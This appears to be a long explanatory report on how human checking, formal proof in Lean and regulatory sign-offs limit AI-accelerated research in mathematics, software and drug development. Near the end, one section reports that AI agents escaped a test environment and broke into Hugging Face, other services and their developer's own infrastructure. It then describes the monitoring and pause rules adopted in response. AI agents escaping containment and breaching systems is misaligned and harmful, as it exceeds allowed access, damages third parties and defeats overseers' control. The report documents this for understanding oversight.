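*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines human review in more than 2,000 public repositories of AI research software. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The difference disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a small number of very active AI users may account for it.

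### AI that reviews AI

If human checking is the limit, AI can do some of it by rejecting bad drafts before a person sees them. In the three-hour task with a 46 percent success rate, suppose that an AI reviewer accepts every good draft and rejects 80 percent of the bad ones, and that the agent tries again after each rejection. About 81 percent of the drafts that reach the researcher are good, and human time falls from 2.3 hours to 1.3. If the reviewer rejects just 20 percent of bad drafts, human time falls only to 2.2 hours.

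In both cases the researcher still checks every accepted draft. Skipping that check would cut human time to the 0.2 hours spent on briefing, because nobody would find and redo the remaining failures. But then 19 percent of the results would be wrong with the better reviewer, and 48 percent with the worse one.

A reviewer is most likely to miss an author's errors when the two share the same weaknesses. If two reviewers each miss 30 percent of errors, both will miss 9 percent if their misses are independent, but 30 percent if they miss the same ones. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI models from the same family tend to miss the same errors because they share their design and training data.

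In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested whether adding a second model as a reviewer catches more errors, using 30 pieces of AI-written code and text with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the work found 42.7 percent of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by another developer's model raised the figure to 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from a more capable reviewer rather than from using two different models.

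Using models from different developers does not guarantee that their errors are independent. Song cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so shared mistakes could make up a larger part of the remaining errors as AI improves.

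AI reviewers can also trust the work they receive too much. Lijo had one Anthropic model check financial briefs written by another against company filings, with 40 drafts in each condition. When the reviewer was told, correctly, that 30 percent of the drafts contained an error, no errors got through. When it was told the rate was 3 percent, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. Telling it to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference.

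Developers who use AI reviewers still spend time on review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89 percent of surveyed developers said they check whether AI comments on the code they are reviewing are valid. The survey did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of handling more code. This may be partly because, as some interviews suggested, teams with the most code to review are the most likely to adopt it.

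AI review is more useful when the reviewer can compare the work with something the author did not produce. In Lijo's experiment, whenever the reviewer looked up a line in the filings that exposed an error, it corrected the error. A laboratory could have an AI reviewer repeat an analysis from the raw instrument data instead of reading the finished report. In mathematics, a proof assistant can check every step of a formal proof without relying on another model's judgement.

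## Mathematics, where proofs can be checked by computer

A proof assistant checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic, so the result does not depend on a reviewer's care or knowledge. Lean, created by the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. It dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

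### How Lean checks a proof

De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, the slides for a talk, uses the fact that 3 is an odd number as a first example. In Lean it looks roughly like this:

```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem three_is_odd : odd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The first line defines a number n as odd if there is some whole number k for which n = 2k + 1. In the second line, the formal statement that 3 is odd comes before the `:=`, and the proof comes after it. The proof supplies 1 as the value of k, and the command `decide` makes Lean check whether 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. If the author had supplied 2 instead, Lean would have rejected the proof because 3 does not equal 5.

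Commands such as `decide` can be complicated and contain bugs, and AI models that write proofs make mistakes. A small program called the kernel checks every step of the proofs they produce against the rules of logic, so only the kernel has to be correct. Other programs can also check the same proof independently.

The kernel has also had bugs, some of which could in principle let someone prove a false statement. People who receive a surprising proof therefore run a few more checks. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) lists the usual ones: whether the file compiles, whether the author changed the theorem's statement, and which axioms (unproved assumptions) the proof relies on.

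Writing formal proofs by hand is slow because Lean needs every step that a human reader would fill in. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in February 2026, using AI to translate a research paper into Lean was still hard and produced poor code. Nine months later, more than a dozen mathematicians in Taylor's circle had verified papers this way.

### What cheap checking changes

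Without a formal proof, experts have to read a long argument to find out whether it is right. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In 1908 a prize for a proof drew 621 incorrect attempts in the first year, as Anthropic recounts. When Andrew Wiles presented his proof in 1993, reviewers worked on it for two months before a question from one of them exposed a serious gap, which Wiles took a year to repair.

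AI makes this problem worse, because it produces plausible arguments much faster than people can read them. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after experts had commented, the company considered at least five attempts likely to be correct, but one that it had been confident about turned out to be wrong. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Anthropic that checking mathematics written by language models is typically "an extremely costly human-led process".

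A formal proof removes most of the work of checking a result, because a computer can verify the proof without anyone having to read it. Someone still has to read the statement and its definitions.

Automatic checking also makes it worthwhile to try many times and discard the failures. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one out of 100 independent attempts. With 300 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 95 percent. If an expert needed a day to review each attempt, reviewing them all would take more than a working year. Lean would pass only the correct proofs, about three on average, while a test that passed 10 percent of bad candidates, like the compound screen described earlier, would also pass about 30 wrong ones.

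A model can use the same check while it is working. Anthropic found that Claude appears to test its ideas by formalizing parts of a proof, much as it might run a numerical simulation. Developers can also reward a model during training whenever Lean accepts its proof, without paying anyone to grade the answers. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way, and in 2024 AlphaProof and a second system together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

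Formal checking also helps with long projects in which every part has to be right. A typical paper of more than 100 pages in Taylor's field, partial differential equations, has five or six largely separate parts that must fit together at the end. As in Kremer's O-ring model, a mistake in one part can ruin the whole paper. Taylor and his collaborators verify parts of a paper as they go, which lets them take bigger risks with the rest.

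### The results of 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it published results on about 9 percent of them.

The failures matter when estimating what a result costs. In August, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems on which there had been no progress for at least a decade, and said it spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If every problem in the October release had cost $2,000, each of the 372 results would have cost about $21,500 with the failures included, which is still less than a mathematician's annual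 salary.

About 45 percent of the October manuscripts came with Lean code. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts without it because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Three out of 722 is a low rate, but roughly 400 of the manuscripts had no formal proof, and people had barely started reading them.

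Two other projects formalized theorems that people had already proved:

| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Classification of finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Anthropic | Axiom Math |
| Human proof | 129 pages, plus the earlier work it uses | about 15,000 pages by about 100 people |
| Lean code | 13 million lines | 43.1 million lines |
| Time | 11 days | 24 days |
| Written by | dozens of AI agents | dozens of AI agents |

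Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally suggested priorities. The first attempts failed because the AI agents lost track of what they had done. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that mapped all the statements and how they depended on one another. Agents usually checked whether a statement was true before others tried to prove it. This caught several false statements early that they could otherwise have spent days trying to prove.

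The classification of finite simple groups lists all of these groups, which are the basic building blocks of symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes staff directing the agents, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, credits 31 people. The work found 34 noteworthy problems in the published proof and many small ones. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which is true although its published proof was wrong (Cook, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, 2026). Mathematicians had relied on the classification for decades without a fully correct written proof.

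Several of the year's results settled famous questions. In November, Anthropic published a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which includes the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in papers dated December 4, and Lean checked the main result, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

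Some of these proofs contain new ideas. Mathematicians have long asked how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The best lower bound had been five, from a computer-assisted argument with a large network of points. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, reports that an OpenAI model raised the bound to six with a new approach that made searching for a larger network unnecessary. When he first heard of the result, he assumed the model had done such a search. The models in TasteVal, by contrast, only reused or modified published ideas.

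AI systems also duplicate one another's work. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the techniques look similar, and also credits both companies with refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another central assumption in computer science. These two cases show that the number of proofs can overstate how much new mathematics there is, though they don't show that AI duplicates work more than human mathematicians, who also race for famous results.

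### Confirming that the statement is the right one

Lean checks that a proof establishes its statement, but not that the statement is what the mathematician meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles. The statement is false because it covers all natural numbers a, b and c, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

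A mistake like this is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A formal statement that is true but weaker than intended is worse. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, the theorem would apply to no numbers, and Lean would accept a very short proof. Incomplete formalizations can mislead readers in a similar way. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960. Its code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

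The amount of checking left for people varies greatly. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line, and software confirmed that it matches the expert-reviewed version in Mathlib, Lean's main library. The classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them for groups that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. At 100 lines an hour, reading those definitions would take 56 hours, whereas reading all 43.1 million lines would take more than 200 working years. The proof assistant has removed nearly all of the review, but as of November 12 the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

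The best evidence that these definitions are right is that Axiom proved the theorem. If one of the exceptional groups were defined incorrectly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the claim that the list is complete would be false. This reasoning works well for a classification, but many theorems are less sensitive to errors in their definitions.

People can quickly learn to check formalized statements. Taylor, who had little programming experience and describes himself as probably the worst student in his Lean course, found that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to confirm that AI had formalized his own papers correctly. Checking someone else's paper in another field would presumably take longer, because the reader also has to know what the author meant.

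Compiling the code also takes computing resources. When Buzzard tried to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he also looked for signs of cheating by having an AI agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, which left him about 100 lines to examine.

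### Simplifying and explaining

Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that, the day after OpenAI's October release, humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. One of them proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on for most of her career. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and it scattered the properties of its central construction over many pages. She got a usable summary by asking OpenAI's Astra model to collect those properties.

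Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about most of the release in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*. They also discuss OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The model found solutions in which the flow becomes infinitely fast in a finite time. The seven mathematicians have little doubt that the result is correct, because it has a formal proof, but they find the written version mostly incomprehensible.

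Where researchers have published AI results under their own names, much of their work has gone into making the proofs understandable. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) solved a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point of a network at the lowest total length or cost, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. The paper's algorithm finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without using random choices. The paper credits the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra, and describes the human part as carefully verifying the proof, then simplifying and clarifying it.

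Alman and Vassilevska Williams divided the work with AI in a similar way in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). One of their two problems is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. This was thought to take about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and the new method takes about n^1.9992. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two computer scientists simplified and strengthened it. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), on a related network problem, gives more detail about how researchers simplified the AI's work. Claude Opus 5.5 found the first algorithm and a result about how hard the problem is. The researchers then replaced a complicated way of dividing up the network, swapped one subroutine for a standard tool, and connected the hardness result to earlier work.

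A simpler proof is easier to check and reuse, and often shows what made the problem hard. AI can probably do more to simplify and explain proofs than it does now. In the same project, GPT-6 Astra proofread the manuscript, and Moshkovitz's experience suggests that one model can explain a proof better than the model that wrote it did. But Lean doesn't measure clarity, so someone has to decide which explanation is useful to other mathematicians.

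Referees also have to judge whether a result is new. An AI-written proof may repeat an idea published decades ago, and Lean will accept it anyway. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), whose ideas came partly from work with GPT-6 Astra, states that the researchers verified originality as well as correctness.

### Choosing problems and deciding what matters

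Most of the problems that AI solved in 2026 came from people. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, describes a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. They cared about it because they had shown that, if true, it would rule out a large class of speedups from quantum computers. AI proved it 17 years later. Mathematicians had therefore already spent the hours needed to find good questions when the models started work, and the number of problems AI has solved depends partly on this large stock of questions chosen by people. It is unclear how quickly AI or people will replace that stock.

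A reader may also be unable to tell from the theorem alone why an answer matters. For a list of a million numbers, reducing n² steps to n^1.9992 saves about 1 percent, and the new method's overhead may well outweigh that saving. The result matters because computer scientists had assumed that no such improvement was possible, and had used this assumption to argue that many other problems have no fast solution either. Someone now has to work out which of those arguments still hold.

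Formal proofs can also be correct but of little use. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize results on the densest way to pack spheres, which a team of mathematicians was already formalizing. According to Avigad and colleagues, the team found that cleaning up the AI-generated code was more trouble than starting again, so they threw it away and wrote their own version, still with plenty of help from AI. Buzzard likewise intends to continue his formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which follows a more modern proof.

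Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on its October release called it "the beginning, not the completion". By November, Aaronson could no longer write about every major result in his own field.

### How many effective mathematicians?

The number of effective researchers in mathematics now depends heavily on what counts as output. If the output is correct theorems, AI can already do nearly all the work once someone has stated the problem, and more computing power produces more theorems. If the output is mathematics that people understand and can use, human reading is one of the steps that limit it. If finding and checking proofs used to take 60 percent of mathematicians' research hours, and AI cannot help with the rest, this output can grow at most 2.5 times, the same limit as in the laboratory where AI took over the analysis.

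The true figure probably lies between these extremes, because an unread theorem still has some value. A cryptographer may need to know only that an assumption is false, and other proofs can build on a formal result that nobody understands. Buzzard concluded from the Fermat project that AI-written formal mathematics is now robust enough to build on. Avigad and colleagues, however, argue that the point of proving theorems is to understand more and to find new connections. In their view, a badly made library could be worse than none, because it would discourage people from making a good one.

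A given paper also has fewer qualified readers than the size of the profession suggests. If an expert needed a month to understand each of the 722 manuscripts, reading them all would take about 60 years of work. Tens of thousands of research mathematicians could easily share that work if any of them could read any paper, but perhaps a few dozen people can read a given paper on the Unique Games Conjecture.

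### Software as a middle case

Programs, like proofs, are formal objects, so people can prove things about them. A proof can cover every possible input to a program, while testing covers only some. Writing such proofs used to take a lot of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company and its partner Theorem report that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases it first had to fix bugs it found.

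The proofs are as strong as those in mathematics, but they often establish only narrow claims. One set shows that certain test programs, built from a library for a type of computer chip, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The programs have to run one operation at a time, and the proofs do not show that the answers are useful.

People therefore have to decide what a program should do, and this can be harder than stating a theorem. A compression program is easy to specify, because decompressing a compressed file should give back the original. De Moura describes how a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved the new version correct. A program that recommends treatments to doctors has no such simple specification. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) had AI write both the specifications and the proofs for three existing programs. The AI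 produced more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot, so the method is useful even with almost no human labour. But someone still has to read the specifications to know whether the theorems cover what the drone's owner cares about.

The program described in a proof can also differ from the actual program. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a process in which tools translate cryptographic code from the programming language Rust into Lean, and AI systems then prove that the translation meets its specification. Lean's kernel rejects any invalid proof from the AI, but it could miss a mistake in the translation because it checks only the translated program. The compiler and the chip also have to behave as the proof assumes.

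### Why a proof does not replace an experiment

This gap is much larger in the natural sciences, where a proof is about a model of the world. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result shows that the equations allow a flow to become infinitely fast, but not that water can do so. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, while water consists of molecules, so the equations stop describing water accurately long before its speed would become infinite.

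In the drug project, a researcher might assume that the body removes half of the compound every six hours. Lean can then prove that a dose of 100 milligrams leaves 6.25 milligrams after a day. If a patient with a damaged liver takes twelve hours to remove half of it, 25 milligrams remain, four times as much as predicted and perhaps enough to make the next dose dangerous. The proof is still correct, but to find out how quickly patients actually remove the drug, someone has to take their blood and measure how much of the drug is in it.

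## Where rules and institutions require a human decision

Before anyone can take blood from a patient in a drug trial, an ethics board has to approve the trial and a qualified investigator has to take responsibility for the patient. These are sign-offs, which are decisions or signatures that a law, regulator, funder or institution requires from an accountable person. Even if AI could make such a decision just as well, a person would still have to make it until someone changed the rule.

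Some rules are easier to change than others. Regulations have the force of law, and only the government can relax them. Funders and journals set conditions for funding and publication, and can revise them with a notice. Other human decisions are only customary. For example, researchers usually choose their own questions, but no law requires this. The table lists the main sign-offs in US research, including those of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest funder of medical research.

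| Sign-off | Source of the rule | Who decides | Limit on how much one person can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies on people | Law | Ethics board of at least five members | None, but riskier studies need a meeting and a vote |
| Care of patients in drug trials | Law | Qualified investigator | None stated, but the investigator must supervise |
| Laboratory safety studies | Law | Study director | None stated, but each study has one director |
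| Animal experiments | Law and funding conditions | Animal care committee | None stated |
| Work with engineered genes | Condition of NIH funding | Biosafety committee | None stated |
| Patents | Law | Human inventor | None, but the inventor must have conceived the invention |
| Journal articles | Journal policy | Every author | None in the main guidelines |
| NIH grant applications | Funder policy | Principal investigator | Six applications a year |

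### Ethics boards

Two sets of US regulations require ethics review. The Common Rule, in Part 46 of Title 45, covers most research on people that federal agencies conduct or fund. Part 56 of Title 21 covers trials of drugs, medical devices and other products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, whoever pays for them. Under both, an institutional review board decides whether to approve a study, require changes or reject it.

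eCFR's *Institutional Review Boards*, the government's online text of Part 56 as of June 2026, requires a board to include a scientist, someone whose main concerns lie outside science, and someone with no tie to the institution. More than half of the members have to attend a meeting, including a nonscientist, and more than half of those present have to vote in favour. On a board of five, three members can therefore hold a meeting and two can approve a trial. The board may invite outside experts, but they cannot vote. An AI system could advise the board in the same way.

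An institutional review board has to find that the researchers have minimised the risks through sound design and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge (East Carolina University, *2018 Code of Federal Regulations (Common Rule) Criteria for IRB Approval*, 2021). AI may become better than any board member at estimating how many patients a drug will harm, but whether the knowledge is worth that harm is a question of values, which is one reason boards include non-scientists.

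Part 56 doesn't limit the number of studies a board may approve, so faster preparation would let the same people approve more. Suppose each of five members reads a proposal for two hours and the board then discusses it for 20 minutes, for a total of 11.7 hours of members' time. If an AI summary cut the reading to half an hour each, the review would take 4.2 hours, and the board could review 2.8 times as many studies in the same time. This works only if the summary includes the risks a careful reader would have noticed.

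Riskier studies need a meeting of the full board. Minimal-risk research and minor changes to approved studies can go through expedited review, in which the chair or an experienced member can approve the work alone but only the full board can reject it. The FDA can also waive any requirement in Part 56, including ethics review, for particular studies or classes of research, so it could relax some of these rules without new legislation.

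### Investigators in drug trials

An ethics board approves a clinical trial, but an investigator is responsible for the patients in it. Under U.S. federal regulations (21 CFR Part 312), the sponsor, usually the company developing the drug, must choose investigators with suitable training and experience. Each investigator signs a commitment to "personally conduct or supervise" the trial. The investigator must obtain patients' informed consent, keep accurate records, and immediately report serious adverse events, with an assessment of whether the drug may have caused them. Patients may receive the drug only under the supervision of the investigator or a subinvestigator who answers to the investigator.

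AI can draft the records and suggest whether the drug caused an adverse event, which leaves the investigator time for more patients. Part 312 sets no maximum number of patients per investigator, but it does require real supervision. An investigator who signed for a thousand patients without knowing how they were doing would be breaking the promise to supervise them.

Sponsors have more freedom. A sponsor can be a company, and it can transfer any or all of its duties to a contract research organisation if it describes the transfer in writing. The contractor then faces the same penalties as the sponsor would for failing to carry them out. Either organisation could use AI for most of the paperwork, although the sponsor still has to select a qualified monitor to follow the trial's progress.

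A sponsor can usually start a trial 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency objects. Once the FDA has put a trial on hold, the sponsor may not resume until the agency lifts the hold. The agency has 30 days to answer a complete request to lift it, but the sponsor must keep waiting even if that deadline passes. AI can help the sponsor write a complete request in an afternoon, but the agency can still take 30 days to answer.

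The January 2025 international guideline for clinical trials, ICH E6(R3), similarly allows investigators to delegate tasks but leaves them with the ultimate responsibility. Under it, the amount of oversight should match the risk. The guideline has legal force only where a country's own rules adopt it.

### Laboratory, animal and biosafety rules

Companies run laboratory safety tests on a drug, usually including animal tests, before giving it to people. Part 58 of Title 21 puts a study director in charge of each of these safety studies. The director is the "single point of study control", according to the regulation's text on FindLaw, and is responsible for interpreting and reporting the results as well as for the technical work. The director must make sure that staff follow the approved protocol, record and verify all the data, and document and correct unforeseen problems. Part 792 of Title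 40, as published on eCFR, has a nearly identical rule for safety studies of industrial chemicals.

Only one person can hold final responsibility for a study, though that person can direct several. If a director used to spend 200 hours on each study, and AI took over everything except 40 hours of verification, the director could take on five times as many. These rules do not cover the exploratory work that comes before a safety study, such as searching for a target or designing a molecule, so AI can do that work without a study director's signature.

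In the United States, an animal care committee has to approve most experiments on animals. It considers whether the experiment is justified, whether there are alternatives, and how the researchers will limit pain. One designated member can approve a proposal for the whole committee unless another member asks for a full discussion.

In Britain, the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 requires a licence for the establishment, a licence for the project, and a personal licence for everyone who carries out procedures on the animals. AI can plan a mouse study without a licence, but a licensed person has to inject the mouse. If AI made planning ten times as fast, a British laboratory would soon run short of licensed staff.

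Biosafety committees oversee work with engineered genes. In the US, their authority comes mainly from NIH guidelines, which institutions have to follow as a condition of funding. A committee has at least five members, including two from outside the institution, and assesses whether the laboratory can contain the organisms safely. Some experiments need its approval before they start, but for lower-risk ones the researcher only has to notify the committee when the work begins.

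### Inventors, authors and applicants

Under US patent law, an inventor must be human. A federal appeals court confirmed this in 2022 in *Thaler v. Vidal*, after the computer scientist Stephen Thaler named his AI system as the inventor on two applications. In November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) replaced its 2024 guidance on inventions made with AI. The new version, *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025), still requires a human inventor and applies the same legal standard whether or not the inventor used AI. Rich and Borella (2025) point out that both versions rest on the same court decisions, and the new one mainly encourages examiners to interpret them more flexibly.

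To count as an inventor, a person must have conceived the invention by forming a definite idea of it in its complete form. A legal commentary on Mondaq advises applicants to ensure that at least one person conceived each element of what they claim. The patent office rarely has reason to check, because it presumes that the named inventors are the real ones, according to Dinsmore's *Revised Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (Implements Executive Order 14179)*. The question is more likely to come up later, when a competitor challenges the patent.

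Signing a patent application does not make a chemist the inventor. If AI designed a molecule without a person conceiving it, the company may have nobody to name as the inventor. It could still study and sell the drug, but it would have more trouble stopping competitors from copying it, which would make a large trial harder to justify paying for. Companies therefore have a reason to keep chemists involved in molecular design even if AI can do the work without them.

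Journals also require a person to take responsibility for each article. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires every author to approve the final version and be accountable for the work. It excludes chatbots as authors because they cannot be responsible for accuracy, integrity and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises editors and publishers, takes the same position. Neither committee limits how many articles a person can sign. An author who approves a hundred AI-written articles a year meets the formal approval requirement but probably cannot answer for everything in them.

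In July 2025 the NIH announced that it would accept at most six applications a year from each principal investigator, after noticing that some researchers were submitting very large numbers, in one case more than 40 in a single round. It also stopped treating applications substantially developed by AI as the applicant's original ideas. A researcher who used to write four applications a year can now submit only two more, however quickly AI could draft them. The cap does little harm to science, since the NIH's budget does not grow when it receives more applications.

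### One drug's timetable

Rentosertib shows how much of a drug's development these sign-offs take up. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. One AI system ranked the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, above the alternatives, and another designed the molecule. Insilico Medicine (2026), which developed it, reports that it takes an average of 12 to 18 months to find a candidate ready for preclinical development, compared with a typical 2.5 to 4 years. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after that stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic", according to Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*.

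The company identified the target at the end of 2019. In a later trial in China, 71 patients took one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. Those who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while the placebo group lost 20.3 millilitres. With only about 18 patients in each group, the result was promising but far from conclusive.

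GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reported that Insilico Medicine hoped to begin a larger trial of its drug by the second half of 2025, depending on talks with regulators. The company gave the drug to the first patient in that trial in September 2026. Those talks, fundraising or ordinary preparation may have caused the delay.

The trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients for 52 weeks each. Proffitt gives the company's planned dates, which imply the following timetable:

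| Stage | Planned dates | Months | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting patients | September 2026 to November 2028 | 26 | Finding willing patients, opening hospital sites |
| Treating the last patient | November 2028 to November 2029 | 12 | Progress of the disease |
| Analysing results and applying for approval | November 2029 to March 2030 | 4 | Data checks, statistics, writing |
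| Waiting for approval | March to September 2030 | 6 | Regulator's review |

The total is 48 months, at the upper end of the lead investigator's estimate of three to four years. Only the last six months consist entirely of waiting for a regulator, so approval on the day the application arrived would cut the total to 42 months. AI could probably do much of the analysis and writing, and cutting that stage to one month would save another three months.

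Recruitment takes more than half of the time. Under the plan, about 50 sites would each enroll one new patient every four months on average. Some of this time goes on getting each hospital to agree to take part and someone to approve the research there. But most of it probably goes on finding people with a fairly rare disease who meet the entry criteria and want to join. AI could help by searching medical records for suitable patients. Halving the recruitment time would save 13 months, more than twice as much as abolishing the regulator's review.

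Even if recruitment took half as long, analysis and filing together took a month, and approval were instant, the trial would still take 26 months. The last patient's treatment takes up twelve of those months. It lasts that long partly because the drug has to slow a disease that worsens over months and years, and partly because of what regulators accept as evidence. If they accepted a 12-week measurement, like the one in the earlier trial, the wait could be about nine months shorter.

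The trial of a competing drug gives a reason to be careful about this. Bristol Myers Squibb tested admilparant for the same disease in about 1,255 patients, and also measured lung function after 52 weeks. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the 60-milligram dose significantly slowed the loss of lung function, but the effect of the 120-milligram dose did not reach statistical significance. The company has not published the size of either effect, so the doses may have worked about equally well. Still, the result would have surprised people who expected the larger dose to do better, and a model trained on earlier data might have predicted that too.

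A company's scientists can work on other drugs while one trial runs, so a long wait does not necessarily reduce the number of effective researchers. Insilico, for example, has nominated 31 preclinical candidates, and 13 of them have been cleared for human trials. Ten times as many candidates would need ten times as many patients, trial sites and hours of review, but the six-month wait would not become ten times as long if regulators hired enough reviewers.

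Waiting does more harm when researchers need the result before they can take the next step. If each new drug for a disease built on the results of a four-year trial of the last one, only five trials would fit in 20 years, even if AI could design each drug in a day.

### Pauses inside an AI company

Organisations set some sign-off rules for themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Fortune (2026), they also broke into four other services. OpenAI also discovered that its agents had compromised the company's own research infrastructure.

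On July 20 OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran code for training. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how staff then examined each type of work separately to decide whether it could safely resume. In mid-August the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company reported that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

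Some research continued during the pause. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra, then an unreleased model, went to testing the new safety and security measures.

On August 7, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and restricted it to more secure computers. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2 percent, while that allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent. OpenAI reports that the increase made up for about 85 percent of the decrease. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the workloads the company analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

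Restricting one model therefore delayed work on that model much more than it reduced total research computing, because researchers found other uses for the machines. Some of the substitute work was probably less valuable, since the researchers hadn't chosen it in the first place, but the company's figures don't measure this. A restriction meant to slow AI research in general would have to cover the substitute work too.

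OpenAI also changed how quickly people have to decide. Its monitoring system is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff from three teams get a message and are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. By comparison, a drug sponsor has up to five working days under Part 312 to stop a trial after deciding that the drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk.

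The 30-minute rule leaves the decision to people without making the agents wait for routine approval. Under this rule, too many alerts would either stop a lot of harmless work or overwhelm the staff. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

### Keeping sign-offs and making them faster

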